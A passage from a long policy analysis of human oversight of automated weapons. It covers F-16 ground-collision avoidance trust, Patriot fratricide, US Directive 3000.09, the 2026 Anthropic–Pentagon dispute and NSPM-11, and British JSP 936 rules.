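A new kind of nuisance activation worried pilots in the second year, but their trust in the system continued to rise. Lyons attributes the rise to the pilots' understanding of the problem and their ability to control the system. By the third year, a fix was coming. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong link between how useful pilots considered the system and how much they used it.

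These results cannot show how much the video contributed, because the saves, the practice function and better teaching all arrived during the same years. The researchers also passed their findings to engineers who improved the system. Fewer pilots answered each year, and those who did may have been more enthusiastic. Even so, the change from disuse in the first year to near-universal trust in the third was large, and the system's performance justified greater trust.

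About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, so their trust rested on teaching, practice and other people's stories. Such trust can be well founded, but a dramatic rescue makes a better story than a fault, so it could also be higher than the system's reliability warrants. Lyons also notes that the chevrons had become part of training and operations for strafing, which is diving at a ground target to fire the aircraft's gun at it. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. If pilots now use the chevrons to decide when to pull up, they may be using some of the safety margin in ordinary flying, though Lyons does not report whether they fly lower.

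### The number of lives saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The web page giving this figure is undated, but the figure is higher than the laboratory's earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and F-16 units still use it.

The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of the accidents it was built for. Lyons and colleagues more cautiously describe a design goal of preventing up to 98 per cent of past accidents. Future accidents may happen in other ways, particularly if pilots fly differently because they have the system. But the saves are strong evidence that it works. In the student's case, a recording shows the aircraft diving at the ground with nobody flying it.

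### Does the comparison with weapons hold?

Auto-GCAS acts rarely and towards a goal that no pilot disputes. Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles shares both features, yet its crews trusted it too much. The Army had told them to trust it, whereas the Air Force let F-16 pilots see the evidence and, at first, leave the system off. This lesson about how to introduce an automated system could also apply to a weapon.

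If Auto-GCAS pulls up needlessly, the pilot loses a few seconds and perhaps a shot at a target, but when Patriot fired needlessly, it killed the crew of a friendly aircraft. The order of requirements for Auto-GCAS, which puts doing no harm first, is also much harder to apply to Patriot. The pilot suffers from both needless and missed recoveries, so it makes sense to let pilots set the threshold for Auto-GCAS. A Patriot crew that ranks doing no harm above stopping missiles protects passing aircraft but leaves the troops below more exposed, and neither group has any say in the threshold. For the same reason, a pilot's acceptance is good evidence that a collision avoidance system is acceptable, while an operator's acceptance of a weapon is weak evidence about the risk to other people.

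Waiting until the last moment might help with some weapons, as it might have saved the Tornado. The F-16's computer can calculate how long to wait because hills stay in place, but an enemy can move or disguise its forces to make such a calculation wrong. Auto-GCAS also gains information from the pilot's failure to pull up, while a weapon has no comparable signal of whether a lorry on a road is a military target. Deciding that may require judging what the people in the lorry are doing, which a stored map cannot show.

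The greatest difference is in what operators learn afterwards. After a save, they have the pilot's account and a recording, and after a failure, investigators can examine the wreck. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, the attacker may hear from no witnesses and lack enough evidence to identify the dead. Suppose a targeting system is wrong in 10 of 100 strikes and the force discovers only two of the errors. Operators will believe the system is right 98 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90. Even if their trust matches the known record exactly, they will trust the system too much. More experience would not correct this, because each undiscovered error would count as another success.

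Good experience with one machine is also no reason to trust another. Lyons told PsyPost, in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that a later study with fighter pilots had found no evidence that a bad experience with one drone lowered their opinion of similar ones, though he cautioned that this single study needed replication. If pilots also judge each system separately after good experiences, the reputation of Auto-GCAS should not make them trust an autonomous weapon. The pilot's role also differs, because Auto-GCAS needs no supervision, whereas *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) assumes that a pilot with a tactical autopilot must divide attention between monitoring it and other tasks.

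A weapons programme could still copy much of what the F-16 programme did. It could work with operators to measure when an automatic action becomes unacceptable, let them practise safely with the system, and show them the system's record of errors as well as successes. For targeting, compiling that record would mean investigating a random sample of strikes that everyone believes went well, because any undiscovered errors would be among those strikes.

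## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

American weapons programmes must follow Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The US Department of Defense issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with the current version on 25 January 2023. The 2012 version was the first formal policy of its kind in any country, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

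The reissued directive is 24 pages long, up from 15. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Both statements are fair, although several small wording changes affect which weapons get close scrutiny.

### What counts as autonomous

The directive classifies a weapon by whether the weapon or an operator selects its targets. The autonomous class includes "operator-supervised" weapons, such as Patriot in automatic mode, whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but its software may still find, track, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the missile.

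A specific target group is a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", rather than a general class or type of target, such as a model of tank. This definition settles a point the 2006 NATO study left open. Under the directive, the operator who sends a drone swarm to hunt for missile batteries has not selected a target, so the swarm is autonomous.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. Tanks that move at speed *v* for a time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)², which at 30 kilometres an hour is about 20 square kilometres after five minutes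 and 314 after twenty. The larger area gives the drones many more chances to meet vehicles that the operator never saw. At some point the operator has in effect approved a type of target within an area, but the directive does not specify a time or distance at which this happens.

The word "intended" also complicates classification. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. The drones are therefore reportedly run as semi-autonomous weapons, though they could be autonomous ones, and a change of settings or orders could move them from one class to the other. The directive partly guards against this by counting a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for the purpose of approval, and by barring commanders from modifying or using a weapon in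 a way that would need approval without first getting it.

### No rule that a human must be in the loop

As CSIS points out, neither the directive nor any other Defense Department policy required a human in the loop, and the phrase did not appear in department policy at all. Many people mistakenly believe that American policy has this requirement, including officers who need to know the policy for their work. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones and said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people.

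Pelini mistakenly thought that policy forbade him a kind of automation that the directive allows and exempts from its most demanding review. An officer with that belief might leave a useful defence unbuilt. This would be disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but caused by a misread rule rather than by distrust of a machine.

Officials still encourage the belief that the directive requires a human in the loop. In 2026 one said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may be true of current practice, but the department could change the practice without amending the directive.

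The directive requires a weapon to be designed so that the people in charge of it can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate" or require the judgement to come just before the shot. A commander who sends a weapon to search one valley for one hour, knowing what is in the valley, is exercising judgement even if nobody approves the individual attack. Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules.

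### Testing, interfaces and training

These requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. After the first operational tests, the services must test any changes and monitor whether the design or the environment has changed enough to need more testing. If a weapon uses AI, engineers must also be able to reprogram its algorithms rapidly on new data.

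The 2012 text claimed that such measures would "ensure" that a weapon works as expected. The 2023 text claims only that they will provide "sufficient confidence", which is more honest, because tests cannot rule out rare errors. If a system makes an error in a fraction *f* of independent trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

For this chance to fall below 5 per cent, *n* has to be about 3/*f*. Patriot's two errors in 41,000 sorties are a rate of one in 20,500. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's rate is lower, testers would need about 61,000 flights without an error. No programme will run that many, so confidence has to come partly from simulation and partly from records of the weapon in service.

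The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In 2023 the department added the example that the interface should clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The example addresses a problem very close to the one on 2 April 2003, when the Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to ready without bearing in mind that the computer would then fire them.

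The services must certify that operators have been trained, and must periodically review whether training gives operators and commanders an understanding of the system's capabilities and limits. The directive also defines "failure" broadly enough to include human error and faulty interaction between person and machine, which is an advance on treating operator error as a separate problem. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's aims. This allows harm to be weighed against the mission, as any rule for weapons probably must, whereas the designers of Auto-GCAS put doing no harm first.

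### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need high-level approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve development, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures require a new review.

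Reviewers must now verify 14 requirements, up from 11 in 2012. At the first review they check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they check that the weapon, its interface, its doctrine and its training have been shown to allow that judgement together.

According to CSIS, no part of the department had attempted the review by 2022. Allen took this as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was rigorous, but it is weak proof because the review had never rejected anything either. Programme managers may have lacked the technology, chosen a semi-autonomous design to avoid the paperwork, or believed, as Pelini did, that policy ruled out a fully autonomous one. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found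 no direct official statement that it had not.

Four groups of weapons are exempt.

| Exempt from senior review | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the weapon is intended to act autonomously |
| Supervised defence of crewed platforms and staffed installations | Materiel targets only; local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Materiel targets only |
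| Weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | Materiel targets only |

The third exemption, new in the 2023 text, is oddly broad. It covers weapons that defend uncrewed boats against any kind of attack, even though nobody on board would die if the weapon responded too late. Weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt only if they are there to intercept attacks too fast or too large for people to handle.

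"Materiel" is the military word for equipment. The 2012 text instead excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the defensive exemption. Neither wording protects people inside equipment, because an aircraft is materiel even with a pilot aboard. Patriot's defence of troops and bases therefore fits the exemption, even though the system had already mistakenly shot down two aircraft.

The department also dropped a 2012 rule requiring designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets after losing its data link. A weapon that did select new targets would presumably now count as autonomous and need approval, so removing the rule may leave only a small gap. But a tester can check the old rule by cutting the link, whereas the definitions leave more room for argument about what the designers intended.

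The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the weapon's legal review from this waiver. The 2023 directive omits that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

### Three weapons on the decision chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart that helps officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of its questions about exemptions or earlier approvals is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

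The first example is a ship's point-defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. It is autonomous in automatic mode, but the directive exempts it from the review because sailors supervise it, it fires at materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave very little time to respond. This supervision may achieve little. If the radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, the operator has 15 seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the gun before it fires, and five more before impact. In practice, most of the human judgement lies in deciding when to switch on automatic mode and in keeping friendly aircraft out of the way. That may well be appropriate for a gun with such a short range and narrow job.

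The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, is a loitering munition that finds its own target. According to CSIS, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for radar emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and dives into the source. It does this with ordinary software, without machine learning. Its operator chooses a type of target rather than a specific one, so it is not semi-autonomous. No other exemption applies, because it is an offensive weapon and uses explosives, so an American version would need both reviews. A munition whose operator selects one vehicle on a screen would not need them, even if the munition kept chasing that vehicle after losing contact.

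Software that only recommends targets does not go to the reviewers. If it is part of a weapon system, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly allows software to identify potential targets and cue operators to them, provided that an operator decides which to engage. The rules on testing, interfaces and training still apply to it. If the software is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not apply, even if the software and the operator's task are identical.

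Under the directive, an operator who approves 50 recommendations an hour and one who chooses a target after studying the area have both "selected" their targets. This fits poorly with the laboratory evidence. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that wrong recommendations led to worse decisions even when people remained free to reject them.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that directs a force as well as the drones that carry explosives. Their definition would include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Modern command software can fuse sensor data, assign targets and choose which drone strikes them, so it makes little sense to review each drone and ignore the software that commands it. But their definition would still leave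 out software that only makes recommendations. To cover it, the directive would need a test based on how much of the operator's decision the software has already made.

### The Defense Science Board's objection to levels

The directive sorts weapons into classes and avoids numbered levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board had advised the department to give up such levels in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, published a few months before the directive first appeared. The Board thought levels focused designers on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought they gave the impression that a vehicle stays at one setting for a whole mission. Some functions may need a person's approval while others run by themselves, and the mixture changes during the mission. Taylor's imaginary jet, for example, released flares automatically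 while its pilot still flew by hand. The Board wanted designers instead to decide which decisions to delegate, to whom and at what point in the mission, and to make the trade-offs explicit.

Human factors researchers were divided on this. Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods (2013) agreed with the Board in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Mica Endsley defended levels in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), arguing that designers still have to decide how much of a task to automate, whatever they call the decision. The meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues supports her, because they could not have found the lumberjack effect without a way to rank degrees of automation.

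The Board was right that a single number for a whole system, such as Patriot, hides more than it shows. But a number for a single function is useful, as Endsley argued, and Patriot's launch decision was at level 6 on the day White died. The Board's criticism can also be made of the directive's classes, even though they are not numbered. "Semi-autonomous" describes who selects the target but not how the operator came to select it.

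### The five questions

The directive leaves the assignment of functions to the machine mainly to the armed services. They design the weapons and write the procedures, and combatant commanders must then use the weapons as tested and approved. The directive does not require anyone to explain why a particular function should go to the computer, or what the operator's remaining work will be like. An interface that clearly shows who does what is helpful, but it does not ensure that the division of labour is a good one.

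The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is a good test of the operator's chance to intervene. But it sets no minimum time and does not require anyone to measure how long operators need. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and a working console but no independent evidence, and the directive does not require any. It does require the technology and its data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. If that means engineers at a depot, the requirement will not help a crew in action.

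The directive provides only part of what operators need to match their trust in a system to its reliability. It calls for realistic tests, minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, data collection after fielding, and monitoring as conditions change, but it does not say that operators must see the results. It requires them to understand the system's limitations, which could mean knowing that it mislabels one friendly aircraft in a thousand, or only having attended a lecture on the subject.

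The training rule has a similar weakness. The services must certify that operators have been trained, but Hawley criticised the Army for training Patriot crews to pass a certification. The rule does not require operators to practise for incidents in which the system is wrong, or to keep practising. A periodic review of the training could add both, and after 2003 the Army started to include such incidents in its Patriot courses.

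The directive is strongest on testing operator and machine together. The second senior review requires a demonstration that the weapon, interface, procedures and training work as a whole. Exempt weapons must also undergo realistic operational tests, but that demonstration to senior reviewers is not required. The directive does not require testers to report how accurate operators are when the machine is wrong, which is the most informative figure from the experiments.

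### Can anyone check what is "appropriate"?

The United States defends the word "appropriate" on the grounds that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, the US Mission to the United Nations said that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Other relevant factors include the weapon's function, the time available and the ways in which it might fail. The decision chart supports this. If an operator had to approve every burst from a point-defence gun, the ship could be sunk. But letting the Harpy choose among radars for nine hours with no more supervision than the gun gets would be reckless in a crowded area.

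The directive requires senior reviewers to verify that a weapon allows an appropriate level of human judgement, but gives them no measure for doing so. It could let that level vary between weapons and still make it possible to check, by requiring each programme to record what it considers appropriate for its weapon. For a naval gun, the record might specify who may switch on the automatic mode, what they must first know about nearby aircraft, and how quickly a trained sailor should be able to stop the firing. Testers could then check whether real crews met those requirements.

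Hawley saw an earlier undefined standard, "positive human control", reduced to the mere presence of someone at the console. Directive 3000.09 is much more detailed, with rules on interfaces and training, so it would be unfair to equate the two. But those rules describe what a programme must provide, and the department still decides for itself whether its operators can then exercise real judgement.

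The department may not check itself well. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. Four of the ten officials surveyed said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The auditors were examining a 2021 memo, not the directive, but the directive also relies on monitoring after deployment, and officials who do not know whether it will happen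 have probably not planned for it.

### Anthropic and the order to revise the directive

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons and in the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

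The directive could not have settled the argument, because it permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and Anthropic was asking for a limit that American policy does not contain. The department reasonably objected that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights, and that a force cannot plan around software whose maker may withdraw it. But a supplier often knows best where its product fails, and selling it for a task it cannot do reliably would be irresponsible. The testing rules should bring out that knowledge. If a company could see what level of judgement the department considered appropriate for a given weapon, it might also have less reason to write its own rule, though it is only a guess that this would have satisfied Anthropic.

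President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Without naming Anthropic, it requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also orders the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Defense Secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year.

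The memorandum gives little guidance on what the update should say about operators. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This describes a human on the loop at most. A loose reading would allow correction after the damage is done, a lower standard than the directive's current definition of a supervised weapon.

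The 90 days ended on 3 September. Searches up to early December 2026 found no revised directive, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The department may still have issued a revision without announcing it. In April it revised its doctrine for choosing targets unannounced, and Bloomberg revealed the change only in June.

The department is also reorganising the forces that would use such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered work on drones. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. A memo of 30 November sets the timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability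 by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether Congress will include it in the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the Defense Secretary can delegate authority he already has, according to the memo.

The memo also requires the project to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. These career fields could matter more to operators than the new headquarters. Hawley thought the Army reassigned Patriot crews before they became proficient, whereas a soldier who spends a career with uncrewed systems has time to learn how they fail.

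The command would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for design, testing and training, and makes combatant commanders responsible for using weapons as approved. The revised directive would have to assign both sets of duties to a combatant command that also develops weapons.

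## The British rule of context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. American policy contains no such promise. How much the promise rules out depends on what counts as autonomous, and Britain has changed its definition.

### The 2017 definition

The ministry's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, JDP 0-30.2, defined an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". It classed a system that followed preset rules in response to its sensors as automated, however much the system did by itself.

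This standard was very hard to meet. A drone ordered to stop supplies reaching an enemy garrison would have had to understand the purpose of the order well enough to spare a lorry full of refugees and perhaps attack a bridge instead. No weapon in 2017 could do that, so systems that other states called autonomous counted as automated in Britain. The table applies the definitions to three systems discussed earlier, and its last column uses wording that the ministry adopted in 2024.

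| System | US directive | Britain, 2017 | Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval gun in automatic mode, supervised by sailors | Autonomous | Automated | Probably automated |
| Harpy, which attacks radars that match its library | Autonomous | Automated | Arguable |
| Swarm sent to find and destroy missile batteries | Autonomous | Automated, unless it understood why | Autonomous |

Britain could therefore truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while using some that the Pentagon would have classed as autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence complained that Britain's definition differed from those of most other governments.

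A demanding definition of autonomy has some merit, since it discourages people from crediting a machine with understanding it lacks. But it drew the line between automated and autonomous systems in the wrong place for anyone worried about operators, because crews can also place too much trust in a system that follows preset rules, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

The 2024 wording keeps most of the old sentence structure but drops the word "understanding". To count as autonomous, a system now has to be able to act on high-level goals that people set, which some existing machines can do. The ministry also became more cautious about predictability. In 2017 it wrote that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft "will be" predictable, but in 2024 it wrote that the overall activity of an autonomous system "may be".

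### What the 2022 policy allows

The ministry's 2018 concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, argued that armed forces would gain most from combining people and machines well. Concept notes explore ideas and are not binding, but the 2022 policy cites this one and makes teaming the default approach to AI. The policy adds that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable.

The Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise the weapon live or control it beforehand by setting its operating limits. In the second case, nobody needs to see the target or be able to stop the attack. The policy gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

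Britain, like the United States, does not require a human in the loop. Its promise about fully autonomous weapons is also somewhat circular. Britain considers a weapon unacceptable if it attacks without context-appropriate human involvement, but the ministry decides case by case what involvement is appropriate.

Five ethical principles cover all uses of AI, from office work to combat. People must assess a system's effects on everyone it affects (human-centricity), establish who is accountable for it (responsibility), and understand it well enough for their role (understanding). They must also work to prevent unintended bias and harm, and show that the system is reliable and secure. The most useful test, under the responsibility principle, is that a designated duty holder, the person accountable for the risk, should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can control it to a degree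 that matches the risks. The ministry also recognised that software can complicate responsibility merely by sorting and filtering what a decision-maker sees. The American directive does not cover such software when it is separate from a weapon.

### JSP 936 and who answers for a system

The Ministry of Defence turned the principles into detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. A joint service publication (JSP) sets rules for the whole ministry. Part 1, the directive, separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. It covers target recognition, planning aids and personnel software, but excludes things like predictive text and low-risk office tools.

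The British rule is less strict than its use of "must" suggests. The cover note calls much of it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Project teams that cannot comply with a requirement may adapt it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

Each main branch of defence, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer must ensure that every AI project in the branch has people with defined responsibilities, and that there is evidence the project is safe, legal and ethical. The branch's board sends an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. When a system passes from its developers to the forces that will use it, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk.

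Under these rules, the operator is not solely responsible for a system's behaviour. This improves on the response to the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18, when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, although other people had designed the automatic mode and the training.

### A surveillance drone goes through the process

Suppose the Army wants a small drone with software that marks military vehicles in its video. An operator would check each mark and send the vehicle's location to headquarters. JSP 936 would apply to this project because it expressly covers object recognition for surveillance.

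The team takes legal advice at the start and identifies everyone the drone could affect, including the people it films. The team then rates the ethical risk by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
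| Moderate or minor | The branch itself, which may delegate the decision |

AI used in physical attacks merits "special attention". The drone carries no weapon, but headquarters might pass its locations to artillery or feed them into the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sensors to weapons. The team and its superiors have to judge whether either use makes the drone part of an attack.

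The rating has a flaw that matters for human factors. It measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all safeguards are "working as intended", and the drone's main safeguard is its operator. If the software makes *N* marks a day, a share *p* of them are right, and the operator catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

false locations sent per day = *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

In an invented example, an operator receives 200 marks a day, of which 20 are wrong. An operator who catches nine in ten of those errors sends two false locations a day, while one who catches four in ten sends twelve. Two might support a rating of moderate, and twelve a rating of major. The laboratory experiments give good reason to doubt that *c*, the share of errors caught, will be high, yet the team can assume a value for it before anyone has measured it. If that value is too optimistic, the project might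 never reach senior officials.

#### Design and testing

Next the team must analyse how it divides functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. It would have to settle who chooses where the drone searches, who decides whether a shape is a missile launcher, and what the drone does if it loses its data link. Taylor's levels of authority would be convenient for recording the answers. The team must also find out what operators need, turn those needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve operators in testing, both initially and whenever engineers update or retrain the software.

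The team must define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the AI has been shown to work. For this drone it might be daylight, farmland, no snow and a height below 400 feet. Testers must cover the whole domain, including its edges and realistic unusual cases, and show that the software behaves safely outside it. They must keep training, testing and final verification data separate. If the Army buys a civilian drone, the team must also identify how military conditions differ from those the maker expected, such as an enemy who paints or covers vehicles to fool the camera.

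JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in their data so that the software learns to recognise them. This is sensible, but test results based on such data could mislead operators. Suppose the software marks 95 per cent of the images that contain a launcher and 5 per cent of those that do not. If half the images in the test set contain launchers, 95 per cent of its marks will be correct. Over real countryside, where perhaps one image in a hundred contains a launcher, only about 16 per cent of its marks will be correct. JSP 936 also asks for data that reflect real-world distributions, so a careful team would notice the difference, but an operator who hears only the test result will expect the marks to be correct far more often than they are.

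The same care applies to foreign data. In August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Footage from Ukraine would probably help the drone to recognise Russian vehicles. The Army's responsible officer must still be satisfied that the data meet British policy, and testers would have to check whether software trained on footage of Ukrainian fields also works over Estonian forest.

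#### Training and service

On training, the Ministry of Defence comes closest to the research. It wants operators to learn the system's behaviour and limits so that they can "calibrate their trust" under different conditions. Training should include difficult cases that strain the operator and machine as a team and force them back to older methods. For the drone, an instructor might show operators a decoy that the software marks as a launcher, then switch the software off and have them search the video unaided. Hawley wanted similar training for Patriot crews.

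Once the drone is in service, its users must monitor its performance and its surroundings at a rate that suits the context. If the Army sends it to Norway in January, they must notice that snow has taken it outside the conditions it was tested in. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone with the right level of authority has reviewed it. After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones, because a network that learns to recognise a new tank may get worse at recognising an old one. Arming the drone would be a material change and require a new risk assessment.

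### The five questions

| Question | Compulsory in JSP 936 | Recommended, or left to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns functions? | An analysis of the division between person and AI in every mode | Which functions the AI gets |
| Can the operator intervene? | An account of where people are involved and who is accountable | Displays of reasoning and uncertainty; how much time operators need |
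| Is trust matched to reliability? | Performance targets, tests and monitoring | Training to calibrate trust; whether operators see results from the field |
| What training? | Training and supervision until staff are competent | Difficult cases; practice without the AI; how often to repeat it |
| Are operator and machine tested together? | Operators' part in testing; human factors criteria | Measuring how often operators catch the AI's mistakes |

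JSP 936 goes much further than the American directive on the first question because it requires an analysis of functions, even for software that only gives advice.

The British rule is weaker on over-reliance. The foreword contains the phrase "misuse or disuse" of AI, which uses Parasuraman and Riley's terms, but the rules do not mention automation bias, and "bias" in them mainly means skewed data and unfair outcomes. Two provisions come close to addressing it. Where AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information, to show how much influence the AI has. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject matter expert should make additional checks. Both are good practice, but neither is compulsory. An expert who sees the AI's answer first may also be misled by it, so the check would be more useful if the expert judged the raw video before seeing the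 AI's marks.

The requirement to account for human involvement has received too little attention. For every agreed context of use, someone must set out where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is ultimately accountable, and must review the arrangement if the context changes. The American directive has no equivalent. A British record could still be vague, because JSP 936 does not require it to contain anything a tester could measure. The drone's record might read "an operator reviews all detections", or it might specify that an operator has at least 30 seconds for each one and caught 85 per cent of false marks in trials.

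### The first year of the rules

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first annual statements of seventeen defence organisations, each of which had named a responsible officer. The ministry called its implementation "formative". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the statements reported a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, which was the greatest difficulty.

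That shortage affects nearly every step the drone has to go through, including analysing the functions, designing the trials and judging whether a move to Norway matters. The responsible officers do not do this work, because their role is strategic and they neither test nor certify systems. The work of turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems was also still unfinished. The most promising idea in the summary is to put responsible AI officers in military units, where they could report incidents and pass on new guidance, much as flight safety officers do.

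The ministry concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity in each organisation. This may be right, but the organisations assessed themselves, and the published summary does not give the number of systems they reviewed, changed or rejected.

One source of outside criticism is the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry set up in 2021. Its members in 2022 included academics, a BAE Systems engineer and Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons. They helped draft the five principles but had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The panel had met ten times by October 2025 and has reportedly stopped meeting since. If so, the ministry has lost a source of criticism but has not broken any rule, because the panel was informal and no approval under JSP 936 depends on it.

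### "When required"

After a drone summit in Riga in May 2026, Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told reporters that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them (Financial Times, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*).

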